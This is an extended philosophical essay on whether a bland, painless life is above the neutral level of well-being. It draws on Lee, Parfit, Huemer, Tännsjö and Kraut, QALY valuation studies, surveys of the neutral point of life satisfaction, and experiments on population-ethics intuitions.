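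In *The Neutrality of Life*, Andrew Y. Lee argues against Nagel's view that life itself has positive value. He divides the value of a life into two parts, the value of everything good and bad in it and the value of life itself (λ). He then asks how λ depends on τ, the length of the life in years, and considers the most natural answers in turn.

The simplest is that more life means more value:

λ = *a* × τ

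where *a* is some positive number. Imagine an endless life of grey experience, with no pleasure, knowledge or friendship and no satisfied desires. Lee calls it Eternity. Because *a* is positive, the value of Eternity is infinite, and it is better than any finite life, even an excellent one that lasts for 999,999,999,999,999 years. Lee expects very few people to accept this.

One could avoid it by saying that every life gets the same fixed amount *b*, whatever its length. But those who agree with Nagel think that some ordinary human lives are worth living even though they are unpleasant on the whole, so *b* must be large enough to outweigh everything bad that builds up over about 73 years. If all that badness were packed into a life lasting one minute, that minute would be about 38 million times as bad as the average minute of the unpleasant life, since 73 years contain 38,368,800 minutes.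 Lee calls this one-minute life Swift Hell. It would still get the full *b*, so it would be worth living.

A compromise would be for the value of life to grow with its length but level off:

λ = *c*τ / (τ + *n*)

Here *c* is the most that life itself can be worth, and *n* is the number of years it takes to reach half of *c*. If *n* is very large, the formula behaves like the first one, and Eternity is again better than a good human life. If *n* is very small, it behaves like the second, and a short burst of horror is worth living.

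Lee tries 73 years as a middle value for *n*. A 73-year life then gets *c*/2 from life itself, so it is still barely worth living if the bad things in it outweigh the good by slightly less than *c*/2. If the good things in a 73-year life instead outweigh the bad by that same amount, the life is worth slightly less than *c* in total. Eternity is worth exactly *c*, so it is better. The other problem also remains. A one-year life gets *c*/74 from life itself, so it can be worth living even if it is nearly twice as bad, year for year, as the 73-year life that was barely worth living.

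Lee concludes that λ is zero. Life is a container for good and bad things, and the container has no value of its own. If all and only conscious beings have lives in the relevant sense, the same is true of consciousness. Lee suggests that people who think an unpleasant life is worth living may be right about that life but wrong to think its bads outweigh its goods.

Lee considers several ways to avoid this problem. One is to say that the value of life depends on the variety of its experiences, but then a life that contained mild versions of pain, thirst, nausea, anxiety and every other unpleasant feeling might be worth living. Another is to say that life itself has value only in proportion to the good things in it. Lee replies that we would then have no reason to attribute the value to life instead of to the good things.

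A third way out is to say that life itself is good, but that no amount of this goodness can outweigh even the smallest good or bad thing within a life. This avoids both Eternity and Swift Hell. Lee objects that a single pinprick would then outweigh all the value of being alive, so the view can no longer explain why an unpleasant life is worth living. He thinks accepting it amounts to giving up Nagel's position. That seems right for an ordinary human life, which is full of pleasures and pains. But a life that contains nothing except consciousness has no pain to outweigh the value of being alive, so on this view it is still better than nothing.

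Lee's comparison with Eternity can't settle by itself whether life has value. Parfit's Drab Eternity, the endless life of muzak and potatoes, also seems worse than a century of ecstasy, yet Parfit thought each of its days worth living, and few people would infer that faint pleasure has no value. Lee acknowledges a similar puzzle about an oyster with simple pleasures and a very long life, and answers that nearly everyone accepts that pleasure is good, while it is controversial whether life itself is. This is a fair reason to give up the value of life before the value of pleasure, but it doesn't come from the comparison with Eternity.

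### A universe of bare sentience

Suppose a universe contains beings who are conscious but feel neither pleasure nor pain and want nothing. A hedonist who agrees with Lee will say it is exactly as good as an empty universe. So will a desire theorist who counts satisfied and frustrated desires, and an objective-list theorist who leaves consciousness off the list and doesn't count missing goods as bads. The table compares this verdict with the verdicts of people who think consciousness itself is good or bad. Each universe contains 73 trillion years of experience. To make the views comparable, consciousness adds 1 point to a 73-year life if it is good and subtracts 1 if it is bad, and the total view adds up the points from all the lives.

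| Value of consciousness itself | A trillion lives of 73 years | 73 trillion lives of one year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Good, in proportion to length | 10¹² | 10¹² |
| Good, the same for every life | 10¹² | 7.3 × 10¹³ |
| Good, levelling off with length (*n* = 73) | 10¹² | about 2 × 10¹² |
| Bad, in proportion to length | −10¹² | −10¹² |

On two of these views, dividing the same experience into shorter lives makes the universe better, which is hard to believe. If the value of consciousness is instead proportional to how long it lasts, the division makes no difference, but an endless grey life is then better than any finite life.

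If consciousness is good in itself, a universe can also be good even if everyone in it is mildly unhappy. Suppose each life gets 1 point from consciousness and loses half a point because its bads slightly outweigh its goods. Two trillion such lives are worth 10¹² points in total, as much as World A, and three trillion are worth more. Lee calls this the "super-repugnant" version of the repugnant conclusion. It can't arise on his own view, because only lives with more good than bad are worth living.

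A universe full of beings like Dot is different because they feel some pleasure. If consciousness is neutral and faint pleasure is good, each life is worth 40, and a trillion of them are worth 4 × 10¹³. If we instead subtract 1 for each year of existence, the same trillion lives are worth −4 × 10¹³.

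## Is a painless but drab life above zero?

The simplest reason to place a bland life above zero is that it contains something good and nothing bad. Anyone who denies that Dot's life is good for her must find something bad in it, count existence itself as a harm, or deny that faint pleasure is good.

### What readers add to the picture

Many people who recoil from a life of muzak and potatoes think it is bad. In one online discussion of Parfit's essay, a critic wrote that such a life is nowhere near worth living, because boredom and loneliness are severe pains. The critic pointed out that solitary confinement is a punishment even though prisoners are still fed, and doubted that anyone would honestly choose muzak and potatoes over a coma. Others replied that Parfit's people never suffer, so they cannot be painfully bored or lonely. The critic conceded this but still found the example misleading,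 because hardly any human could live that way without pain, so readers picture a much worse life than Parfit meant.

At the opposite extreme, the forum post *The Repugnant Conclusion Isn't* takes literally Parfit's statement that nothing in these lives is bad, which rules out illness, grief, fear, ageing, jealousy and every minor ache. It then adds a beam of sunlight and a slow Sunday morning, and compares the resulting World Z to a Buddhist sanctuary full of enlightened monks. One commenter objected that such monks would feel a good deal of bliss, and that a neutral life would be more like a lifelong coma. The sanctuary may add pleasures that Parfit left out, just as the prison cell adds pains.

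Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, thinks we are bad at judging lives near zero, and could easily mistake a life at −1 for one at 2. Simplifying the life to a single uniform, mild pleasure doesn't help, because we sense that we would be bored, that such a life would be meaningless, and that something would have to be wrong with our minds for us to want nothing else. These thoughts can turn us against a life that is meant to be slightly good. Huemer uses the point to defend the repugnant conclusion, but it also counts against anyone who finds World Z attractive. If we can't use our reactions to distinguish slightly good lives from slightly bad ones, our attraction to the sanctuary is no better as evidence than our aversion to the cell.

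That leaves the argument from the contents of the life, which depends on whether faint pleasure is good by itself. Kraut (2017), in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, argues that pleasure is only one part of a good experience. Someone looking forward to hearing a new orchestra would be deeply disappointed to receive the pleasure without the sound. Kraut compares pleasure to the spices in a dinner, which are only part of what makes it taste good. But a pain with no thoughts or memories attached to it is still bad for whoever feels it, so we would need some reason to think that an equally simple pleasure isn't good. This makes it hard to believe the stronger claim, which Kraut does not make, that pleasure is worthless without the rest of the experience. If that claim were true, Dot's life would have almost nothing good in it.

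### Are ordinary lives much better?

Perhaps we dislike World Z because we greatly overestimate how good our own lives are. Tännsjö (2020), in *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, suggests that the lives in Z may be like ordinary lives, whose ups and downs leave a total of perhaps one "hedon", or unit of happiness. He credits the philosopher John Mackie with first suggesting this. Petersen, in *On the Repugnance of the Repugnant Conclusion*, says Tännsjö has in mind the lives of affluent people in developed countries, including most people who read and write philosophy articles.

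Ryberg (2004), in *The repugnant conclusion and worthwhile living*, similarly argues that much of a privileged person's day is close to neutral, and that the good experiences in the rest of it do not greatly outweigh the bad. He says people overrate their lives because they remember selectively, evolved a drive to stay alive, and adapt their preferences to what they can get. If so, the rarity of suicide is poor evidence that most lives are far above zero. A commenter on the forum post compares life to a hike, where someone with cold, aching feet may keep walking to the destination without enjoying the walk.

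Tännsjö also offers a version of the repugnant conclusion in which the better-off population is ten billion blue whales. They are never hungry or worried, they are always at least half awake, and each enjoys 1,000 hedons over eighty years. The much larger population consists of people like us, who sleep for a third of their lives, spend another third depressed by anxiety, bereavement or unrequited love, and are quite happy for the remaining third, which leaves them with one hedon each. Tännsjö doubts that anyone will find it repugnant to prefer a large enough number of these people to the whales. But readers may prefer the people because people have love and understanding, and that reason would not apply to a huge population of beings like Dot, who have neither.

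Petersen reports an objection by Arrhenius and Holtug, who say that what repels us is the difference between worlds A and Z, whichever of them our own lives resemble. Arrhenius asks us to suppose that everyone alive today is barely above zero. We can either create a vast number of people who are equally badly off, or keep the population the same and make everyone's life excellent. He thinks the second future is obviously better. Petersen is less sure, and compares the choice to one between having a child and giving your seventy-year-old father a drug that makes him very happy for another fifty years. But people may want a child, or dislike drugging their father, for reasons unrelated to how much well-being each option produces.

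Tännsjö can reply that if our lives are like those in Z, we can't imagine the lives in A well enough to compare them. Petersen answers that lives far better than ours are at least logically possible, and that philosophers often test moral principles on cases that are merely possible.

It is also doubtful that ordinary lives are so close to zero. Holtug thinks his own life could be significantly worse and still be worth living. Petersen imagines a man who loses an arm and has to give up golf and tennis for chess and darts, which he enjoys much less. If the man's life had been barely above zero, the accident would have made it worse than nothing, which seems false. Tännsjö replies that members of the Disabled People's Organisation regularly told him that once they had adapted, their lives were no worse than before. Petersen accepts that many people recover in this way. But he spent a year teaching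 philosophy at a day centre for people with mental illness, and all those he talked to said their lives were significantly worse than before they fell ill, but that treatment had made them worth living.

The sample is small and informal, and Ryberg could say that these people overrate their lives as everyone else does. But if adaptation makes people's judgements about their lives unreliable, Tännsjö can't rely on the judgements of disabled people who say they have adapted. Without such judgements, it is hard to see what evidence either side could use.

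A bland life could still be above zero even if Tännsjö is right about ordinary lives. Suppose an affluent woman spends eight waking hours a day at +3 and eight at −2.9. Her day is worth 24 − 23.2 = 0.8. Dot spends sixteen hours at +0.1, so her day is worth 1.6. To a hedonist like Tännsjö, Dot is twice as well off as the affluent woman. Petersen similarly distinguishes a life that is barely worth living as a whole from one in which each day is barely worth living. His example of the first is a "beep-life", which is neutral from birth to death except for a single pleasant moment. Hardly anyone would say that our lives are like that. In the second kind of life, the days can add up to a great deal of value.

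If we put ordinary lives so low, many lives will fall below zero. Tännsjö wonders whether many ordinary lives are worth not living. A commenter on the forum post points out that if zero is above the lives of people alive today, it would be better if they did not exist, leaving aside their effects on others. The post's author finds this entirely plausible. Another commenter objects that many people in poverty think their lives are worth living, and that to disagree we would have to claim to know better than they do. The biases Ryberg describes give some reason to doubt what people say about their own lives, but they don't justify claiming to know better than billions of people we have never met.

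### Is an untroubled mind the best there is?

On minimalist views, no life is above zero. Well-being is the absence of things like pain, craving, frustration and discontent, so a mind with none of these is as well off as a mind can be. Pleasure matters only if it removes or prevents something bad. The philosophers Magnus Vinding and Simon Knutsson have defended such views. A life that is untroubled except for one bad toothache is worth slightly less than 0. Dot's life is worth exactly 0 if nothing in it ever troubles her, but less than 0 if she is sometimes restless before meals, however much she enjoys her food.

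One argument for this starts from moments when we are completely content. A man lying in the grass on a warm afternoon may want nothing about his experience to change, and he might not get up even if someone told him that a more intense pleasure was available. A commenter on the forum post defends tranquilism, the view that contentment is as good as intense pleasure. The commenter thinks intense pleasures appeal to us because they are connected to our goals, or to thrill-seeking and addictive tendencies, and that they would lose their appeal if we were permanently calm and had achieved everything we wanted.

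But pleasure can also surprise people who had no need of it. Suppose the man smells lilac on the breeze and is delighted, though he had not been craving anything. His afternoon seems to have become better. A minimalist can say that he must have been slightly uneasy without noticing it, and that the scent relieved the unease. This may sometimes be true, but if minimalists take every unexpected pleasure as proof of hidden unease, no experience could count against their theory.

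The view also implies that a life of joy, friendship and discovery that includes one pinprick is worse in itself than a life spent in a coma. Minimalists can still value the joyful life for its effects on other people, but they cannot say it is better for the person who lives it.

A minimalist who adds up lives also faces the negative repugnant conclusion. One commenter on the forum post notes that if a life of monk-like tranquillity is neutral, the same life with a mosquito bite is barely bad. If each bitten life is worth −0.01, a trillion of them are worth −10¹⁰, so it would be right to prevent the bites even if this meant creating eleven million lives of torture at −900. The post accepts this kind of result, on the grounds that it is better for one person to be punched in the gut than for ten people to be punched in the arm, and that there seems to be no reason for such trade-offs to stop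 when the numbers grow or the harms become more serious. A minimalist who can't accept this must stop adding, for instance by holding that no number of mosquito bites is as bad as one life of torture.

One can also give priority to suffering without being a minimalist, for example by holding that pleasure is good but an hour of agony outweighs years of it. This priority doesn't affect the value of Dot's life, which contains no pain.

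### What is bad about boredom?

The cell and the sanctuary differ most in whether the people in them are bored. A lack of pleasure alone would not lower the value of a life below zero. Boredom is more than that, since someone in dreamless sleep lacks pleasure without being bored. In *The Unengaged Mind*, Eastwood and colleagues (2012) define boredom as the unpleasant state of wanting, but being unable, to take part in a satisfying activity. They trace it to attention. A bored person can't get absorbed in what is around him or in his own thoughts, notices that he can't, and blames his surroundings. Boredom therefore includes a frustrated wish and a bad feeling. A mind that never wants to be absorbed in anything will not be bored in this sense, however little happens to it.

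*Just Think* (Wilson et al., 2014) tested how people cope with having nothing to do. In its best-known study, participants first tried a mild electric shock and said whether they would pay to avoid another. They then sat alone for fifteen minutes with only their thoughts and a button that would deliver the same shock. Of those who had said they would pay to avoid it, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women pressed the button at least once, and one man pressed it 190 times.

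Some of these people may have pressed the button out of curiosity, not because they found their own thoughts worse than pain. People often accept a little pain for an interesting experience, as when they eat very hot chillies. In reply to the paper, Fox and colleagues (2014) wrote that participants had rated their time alone near the middle of the enjoyment scale on average, which does not suggest that most of them found it unpleasant. Buttrick and colleagues (2019) later repeated a different part of the research with 2,557 people in eleven countries. In every country, people enjoyed solitary activities such as reading more than trying to entertain themselves with their thoughts. We can infer that people prefer having something to do, but not that having nothing to do is below the hedonic zero. We also can't infer from these studies how a mind unlike ours would feel in the same room.

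Suppose an engineer can choose between two designs for a mind that will spend its life listening to muzak and eating potatoes. Either mind would feel the same faint pleasure. The first would also long for something more interesting and often be painfully bored, while the second would never feel that longing or boredom.

| Theory | The mind that gets bored | The mind that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | bad, if the boredom outweighs the pleasure | good |
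| Satisfied desires are good and frustrated ones bad | bad, if the longing outweighs its satisfied wants | good, if it has any wants and satisfies them |
| Objective list, missing goods are not bad | bad, if the boredom outweighs the pleasure | good |
| Objective list, missing goods are bad | bad | bad, if what it lacks outweighs the pleasure |
| Minimalism | bad | neutral |

Removing boredom improves the life on all of these theories, but lifts it above zero on only some of them. On an objective-list theory that treats the lack of knowledge and friendship as bad, the second mind still lacks both, even though this no longer bothers it. Someone who holds this theory may even regret the loss of the longing, because it showed that the first mind cared about something better. Kraut also thinks that frustration, anxiety and sadness can deepen a human life when they are part of a larger whole,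 such as the struggle to overcome a difficulty. But the first mind's boredom leads to nothing, since it can never get the interesting life it wants, so Kraut's point gives the engineer no reason to prefer the first design.

### The oyster's long life

Boredom also affects how much a long life is worth. A person who hears the same tune every day will probably enjoy it less each time. Nebel notes that this gives us no reason to discount the later pleasures of a creature that can't get bored or remember its past. The second half of its life may feel exactly like the first and seems to add just as much value.

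The British idealist J. M. E. McTaggart compared a million-year life full of knowledge, virtue, love and pleasure with an "oyster-like" life that had very little consciousness and only slightly more pleasure than pain. He thought that if the oyster-like life went on for long enough, it would be better, and eventually a million times better. In Kraut's version, the human life is about as long as ours and the oyster feels no pain, so the oyster closely resembles Dot.

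Roger Crisp tells a version of this story in his book on Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1997). A soul in heaven must choose between two lives on Earth, the composer Joseph Haydn's and an oyster's. Haydn will write wonderful music, enjoy success and good company, and die at seventy-seven. The oyster will feel only mild sensual pleasure, like that of a very drunk person floating in a warm bath. When the soul asks for Haydn's life, the angel in charge offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes.

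The blog post *Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32* argues that the soul should choose the oyster's life. Suppose that each of Haydn's days is worth 100,000 and each of the oyster's is worth 0.1. If we simply add up the days, the oyster's total equals Haydn's after 77 million years. Anyone who prefers Haydn's life will object to simple addition, so the post adapts an argument that Huemer uses to defend the repugnant conclusion.

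Huemer starts with a million people at a well-being level of 100. First he raises them all to 101 and adds 99 million people at 1. Then he puts all 100 million people at 3. The first change benefits everyone who already existed and adds only good lives. The second raises total well-being from 200 million to 300 million, raises the average, and makes everyone equal. If both changes are improvements, and if "better than" is transitive, a population of 100 million at 3 is better than a population of one million at 100.

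The blog post applies the same steps to the days of a single life. The first step makes each of Haydn's days a little better and adds an immense number of barely good days at the end. The second replaces this life with one that has a higher total, spread evenly over all its days, which is the life of the oyster. One commenter rejects the second step, finding it less plausible than the claim that it is better to be Haydn. The commenter has a point, because the step loses much of its appeal when we apply it to days instead of people. Sharing well-being equally among people helps those who are worse off, but spreading it evenly over Haydn's days helps no worse-off person, and few of us would make the best day of our lives ordinary to improve a thousand dull ones.

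Those who side with Haydn still have to explain why the oyster's pleasures don't keep adding up. Kraut considers the possibility that they don't because the oyster has no idea of itself as lasting through time. On this view, it has one good now and another later, but these never add up to more good over time, so its life doesn't get better as it gets longer. Dot, who never thinks past her next meal, might be in the same position. But the same reasoning implies that a fish with no idea of its own future would be no worse off suffering agony for a year than for a minute, which is very hard to accept.

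Alternatively, each extra stretch of pleasure might add less value than the one before. Suppose the oyster's first century is worth 1, its second ½, its third ¼, and so on. Its life would always be worth less than 2, however long it lived, so it would never match a human life worth 100. But this doesn't limit the total value of a large number of oysters. A trillion oysters that live for one century each would be worth 10¹², as much as the ten billion excellent lives in World A, and two trillion would be worth more.

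To limit the value of numbers as well, we would have to say that each new oyster's life adds less because other oysters exist. Nebel objects that the value of creating someone would then depend on how many people live on distant planets and how well off they are, even if nothing we do affects them. A commenter on the blog post suggests instead that repeating exactly the same mental state for thousands of years still gives you only one mental state. If the same is true across different minds, a trillion identical oysters are worth no more than one. But then torturing a trillion identical minds would be no worse than torturing one.

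Kraut prefers to say that enough of the best human goods are better than any amount of the oyster's pleasure. He offers no deeper explanation and doesn't think we need one, since we know both kinds of good from experience. He compares the oyster to a student who writes many C papers but is still not as good as a student who writes a few A papers.

A soul who chooses Haydn for this reason can still think the oyster's life is good. Suppose Haydn's life has gone to someone else, and the angel now offers a choice between the oyster's life and no life. If mild pleasure is good and nothing in the oyster's life is bad, the soul should choose the oyster's life and can reasonably ask for a long one.

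## Where do people put the neutral level when asked?

Researchers have asked living people to make choices much like the soul's. Most of these studies measure how bad life would have to get before someone preferred to be dead, because health services and charities often have to choose between lengthening lives and improving them. None of the studies described here covers a life of muzak and potatoes, so applying the answers to Dot takes some interpretation.

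### States of health worse than death

Health economists measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1, and the UK government defines 0 as "a state as bad as being dead". Two years at 0.5 therefore make one QALY. A state can also score below 0.

Many of these scores come from a method called the time trade-off. An interviewer asks a woman to imagine living for ten years with severe back pain and then dying, and offers her a shorter life in full health instead. Suppose she finds ten years with the pain and six healthy years equally good. If a healthy year has a value of 1 and a year with the pain has a value of *u*, then 10*u* = 6, so *u* is 0.6.

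This method doesn't work for a state so bad that she would rather die, since the interviewer can't offer her fewer than zero years. The interviewer instead puts ten healthy years before the ten bad ones. If she finds those twenty years exactly as good as seven healthy years, she would give up three healthy years to avoid the ten bad ones. Then 10 + 10*u* = 7, so *u* is −0.3.

Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan (2026), in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, combined these two methods to produce new scores for the United Kingdom. The EQ-5D-5L is a questionnaire covering mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression, each with five levels of severity. In 2023, interviewers asked 1,200 adults to value ten health states each. The worst state, with extreme problems of all five kinds, scored −0.567, according to *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, a summary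 from ISPOR, the professional society for health economists. At that score, a person would give up more than five and a half healthy years to avoid ten years in that state.

An earlier study for England, *Valuing health-related quality of life*, used the same questionnaire with 996 people and found a value of only −0.285 for the same state. Just 5.1% of states in that study scored below zero, compared with over a third in the values British researchers produced in the 1990s with a simpler questionnaire. People's attitudes may have changed between the studies. NICE, the body that judges whether treatments are worth their cost to the NHS, notes that scores in other countries have shifted substantially over time. But the research teams also analysed their data differently. NICE confirmed in August 2026 that it would adopt the new British scores, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality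 of life*, a page from the ABPI, the drug industry's trade association.

All these studies found that people would rather die than live in the worst states of health. We can't learn much about Dot from them, because she has no health problems. She can move about, wash herself and do her usual activities, and she is never in pain, anxious or depressed. She would score 1, the same as Haydn in good health. Zero on this scale is the point where bad health makes life no better than death, but a person in perfect health can still have a joyless life.

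People seem to care about more than health when they make these trade-offs. *Sick but satisfied* added a level of satisfaction to the description of each state. People were more likely to choose a longer life in poor health over a shorter life in full health when satisfaction was high than when it was low. Even so, a person with low satisfaction may be miserable, unlike Dot.

### Two questions about the same scale

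Surveys of well-being often ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, from 0 for "extremely dissatisfied" to 10 for "extremely satisfied". The average Briton answers 7.51, according to the World Wellbeing Movement (2026). To compare a longer life with a more satisfied one, we need to know which score is neutral. Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, give the example of someone who will live another thirty years at a score of 7 if saved. Saving this person's life is worth 2 × 30 = 60 points if the neutral score is 5, and 5 × 30 = 150 points if it is 2.

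Dupret and Plant work at the Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by how much they improve well-being. They collected eight estimates of the neutral score, and the table lists them in order, all on a scale from 0 to 10.

| What the researchers asked about | Who answered | Average |
|---|---|---|
| The point on a ladder where life is worse than dying | 70 people in Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 |
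| The level where life would cease to be worth living | 79 people in the UK | 1.26 |
| Trading years of life for quality of life | 75 people in the UK | 2.00 |
| Policies that save people from dying | 1,800 people in Brazil, China and the UK | 2.39 |
| The level where they would prefer being alive to being dead | 35 people, probably in the UK | 2.49 |
| Policies that save people from non-existence | 1,800 people in Brazil, China and the UK | 2.54 |
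| Being as satisfied as dissatisfied | 128 people in the UK | 5.30 |
| The lowest acceptable level for living an extra year | 101 people, probably in the UK | 6.05 |

The estimate of 2.00 has been the most influential, although it comes from only 75 people. Tessa Peasgood and colleagues obtained it with a time trade-off, in a paper that Dupret and Plant say is not available anywhere. The British Treasury's guidance on judging public spending cites it. The UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* explains that the Treasury wanted its lowest price for a point of life satisfaction to be consistent with the price it already put on a QALY. The conversion depends on how many points separate a healthy life from the neutral level. If a QALY is worth £60,000 and healthy people score 8, each point is worth £10,000 with the neutral level at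 2, but £20,000 with it at 5.

Samuelsson, Dupret and colleagues (2023), in *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, asked 128 British adults where they would be on the scale if they were "just as satisfied as" they were dissatisfied. Nearly 70% chose 5, and the average was 5.30. The researchers also asked 79 of the same people at what level their lives would stop being worth living, disregarding any effects on others. Of these, 48% chose 0, another 22% chose 1, and the average was 1.26.

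If the trillion people in World Z all rated their satisfaction at 3, one average would be below their rating and the other above it. World Z would be worth 1.74 × 10¹² if the neutral level were 1.26, but −2.3 × 10¹² if it were 5.30. Only one of these totals can be right, but people who gave both answers were not contradicting themselves, because they were answering different questions.

Both averages have problems. Five is the middle of the scale, and Samuelsson and colleagues could not rule out that people chose it because they thought it was the expected answer. The scale also stops at 0, so someone who thinks even a life of extreme dissatisfaction would be well worth living can't choose a lower number. If several people felt this way, the average of 1.26 is too high. But some may have chosen 0 only because it seemed wrong to call any human life not worth living, in which case the average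 may be too low.

One explanation for the gap is that people can be dissatisfied with their lives and still enjoy them. A man who regrets his career and his divorce might still like his garden, his dog and most of his afternoons. He might rate his satisfaction at 3 without feeling that he would be better off dead. Dupret and Plant suggest that a satisfaction score of about 2 may be the point where people expect their happiness to be neutral. A survey could test this by asking the same people to rate both their satisfaction and their average mood. If they are right, a hedonist has no reason to treat 5 on the satisfaction scale as zero, although 5 may still be zero on a scale that runs from unhappy to happy.

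The gap is harder to explain if well-being consists in life satisfaction, because a person who is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied would then seem to have zero well-being. Samuelsson and colleagues respond that this theory is appealing partly because people decide for themselves what makes their lives go well, so perhaps they should also decide at what point life stops being worth living.

The largest survey on the list, by Jamison and colleagues, is not yet published. They asked 600 people in each of three countries to compare policies, some of which saved people from dying and others from never existing. The average answers were almost the same, at 2.39 and 2.54, although philosophers argue at length about how dying differs from never existing. People may see little difference in value between the two, or they may have thought about death in both cases. The survey's scale also mixed several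 ideas of what makes an experience or a life good, so a score of 2.5 on it need not mean the same as 2.5 on a scale of satisfaction.

Dupret and Plant calculate an average of 2.82 for the whole table, or 2.58 if larger samples count for more. The weighted figure depends almost entirely on Jamison and colleagues, whose two questions supply 3,600 of the 4,088 answers. The simple average mixes questions about different things. The six questions about death, non-existence or a life worth living average about 1.9, and the other two average about 5.7. The overall average of 2.82 is higher than every question's average in the first group and lower than both in the second. Dupret and Plant also advise showing how a result changes as the neutral score changes, which seems safer.

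### When my six is your four

People who agree about which lives are neutral may still give them different numbers. If Anna uses 6 for the level of well-being that Peter calls 8, Peter will report a higher neutral level even if both think life stops being worth living at the same point. Samuelsson and colleagues found that people who rated their satisfaction with their own lives one point higher also put the balance between satisfaction and dissatisfaction 0.19 points higher on average, perhaps because they use higher numbers for everything.

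They also asked people what they took the ends of the scale to mean. For 10 out of 10, 42% chose the most satisfied they personally could become, and 34% chose the most satisfied any human could be. Someone with severe depression might give very different scores under these two readings.

The surveys are also hard to compare because the one in Ghana and Kenya used a ladder, while the British ones asked about satisfaction. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) compares these two kinds of question across several worldwide surveys and shows that they produce different rankings of countries, in ways that have no simple explanation. We therefore can't conclude from the averages, 0.56 in Ghana and Kenya and 1.26 in Britain, that Ghanaians and Kenyans are willing to put up with worse lives than Britons.

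### Which parts of the day would people skip?

Researchers can also interrupt people during the day and ask about their current activity rather than their whole life. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill describes an unpublished study of this kind by the psychologists Matt Killingsworth, Lisa Stewart and Joshua Greene, who surveyed 8,500 people. According to Fast Company Middle East's account of the book, the researchers asked people at random times to write down what they were doing and how long it would last. They then asked whether people would skip to the end of the activity if they could, getting the same outcome without the experience. Someone making a cup of tea, for example, could skip straight to drinking it.

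People chose to skip about 40% of their waking hours, according to the blog post *40% of the average life isn’t worth living* (2022). The post's title is a stronger claim than the result supports. At that rate, people would skip 6.4 hours of a sixteen-hour waking day and keep 9.6. If the hours they keep are worth +2 on average, they add up to +19.2, and the skipped hours would have to average −3 to cancel them out. The share of hours skipped doesn't show how unpleasant those hours are.

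People may also skip hours that aren't below the hedonic zero. A student might skip a mildly pleasant train ride to see his girlfriend sooner. In Dot's life, each hour is much like the next, so she has little to hurry towards. If people skip dull hours mainly to reach better ones, the study makes dullness look worse than it would be for her. But people who feel that life is short may refuse to skip even a slightly unpleasant hour, which would make their day look better in the study than it feels.

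The method does have one advantage over the surveys of life satisfaction. A person deciding whether to skip the washing-up only has to judge something she is doing at that moment. She doesn't have to imagine dying, leaving her children or living at 2 out of 10 for decades.

### How much happiness makes a world worth having?

Other researchers have asked people to judge whole populations. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments on how people weigh happiness against suffering and whether they think it is good to add new people to the world.

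In the first experiment, 474 Americans considered a world of 1,000 people, some as happy as if they were falling in love and the rest as unhappy as if they were being tortured. On average, they thought that about 75% had to be happy for the world to be better than nothing. The answer was the same when every person spent part of life in each condition. Participants may have thought that torture is more intense than falling in love, so Caviola and colleagues told a later group of 278 that the good and bad experiences were mild and exactly equal in intensity. The average fell to about 61%. The most common answer was 51%, as we would expect from someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally.

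In the experiment closest to Dot's case, Caviola and colleagues used a scale from −100 to +100, on which 0 feels neither good nor bad and +1 is "only slightly better than being in a neutral state". They divided 356 people into four groups, and each group considered a different mixture of lives. The right-hand column of the table shows the share of happy people at which the total reaches zero, if mild means 1 and extreme means 100.

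| Happy people | Unhappy people | Happy share required, on average | Share at which the total is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| mildly happy | mildly unhappy | 65% | 50% |
| extremely happy | extremely unhappy | 72% | 50% |
| mildly happy | extremely unhappy | 82% | 99% |
| extremely happy | mildly unhappy | 62% | 1% |

The answers in the last two rows are far from what the totals would imply. People who require 82% in the third row would accept a world of 1,000 people where 820 are barely happy and 180 suffer the worst misery imaginable. On the scale, that world is worth 820 − 18,000 = −17,180. Many people seem to have mainly counted the good and bad lives, adjusting only slightly for how good or bad they were.

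We should therefore be careful about using these percentages to decide how much extra weight to give suffering. *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies the asymmetry that Caviola and colleagues found to the life evaluations in the World Happiness Report, and concludes that the world's total well-being is negative. That total also depends on the neutral score. Suppose two people score 7 and two score 3, and each point of negative well-being counts one and a half times. If the neutral score is 5, the total is 4 − 6 = −2. If it is 2, the total is 12, and the extra weight makes no difference because nobody is below neutral.

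It makes no difference to Dot either, since she doesn't suffer. The result in the first row is more useful for her case. If people thought mild happiness was worth nothing, no number of mildly happy people could make up for the unhappy ones, and they would have had to answer 100%. Their average answer was 65%, which suggests that most of them thought a mildly happy life was better than nothing. But the description gave only a level of happiness, so they may have imagined ordinary people with friends and jobs who were only mildly happy.

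Caviola and colleagues also asked people to rate whether adding one new person makes a world better or worse, from 1 (much worse) through 4 (equally good) to 7 (much better). In one study, 369 people considered either an empty world or one that already held ten billion people at level 0.

| Person added | To an empty world | To ten billion neutral people |
|---|---|---|
| extremely happy (+100) | 5.64 | 4.74 |
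| neutral (0) | 4.25 | 4.04 |
| extremely unhappy (−100) | 2.38 | 3.14 |

On average, people thought it slightly good to add a neutral person to an empty world. In an earlier study of 157 people, adding one to a million neutral people scored 4.23. Someone who agrees with Nagel that experience itself is valuable might welcome this, but people may instead dislike the thought of an empty world, or assume that a neutral person would eventually find something to enjoy. A reader who discussed the paper in *The psychology of population ethics* finds it inconsistent to give more weight to suffering and yet think it good to create neutral lives. The two beliefs are compatible if people think that existing is slightly good in itself, but the answers don't show that they had this in mind.

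People were less keen on neutral lives in very large numbers. When 789 people compared civilisations of different sizes, they preferred 10,000 people with neutral lives to 1,000, but one billion to ten billion. They also slightly preferred one billion people whose lives were full of "bliss and joy" to ten billion, so thinking that neutral lives were bad can't be the only reason for their choice. Several said they were worried about overcrowding, although Caviola and colleagues had told them there would be plenty of planets and resources. If people feel this way about ten billion blissful lives, their dislike of a trillion bland ones is poor evidence that bland lives are below zero.

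### Wanting to live and living well

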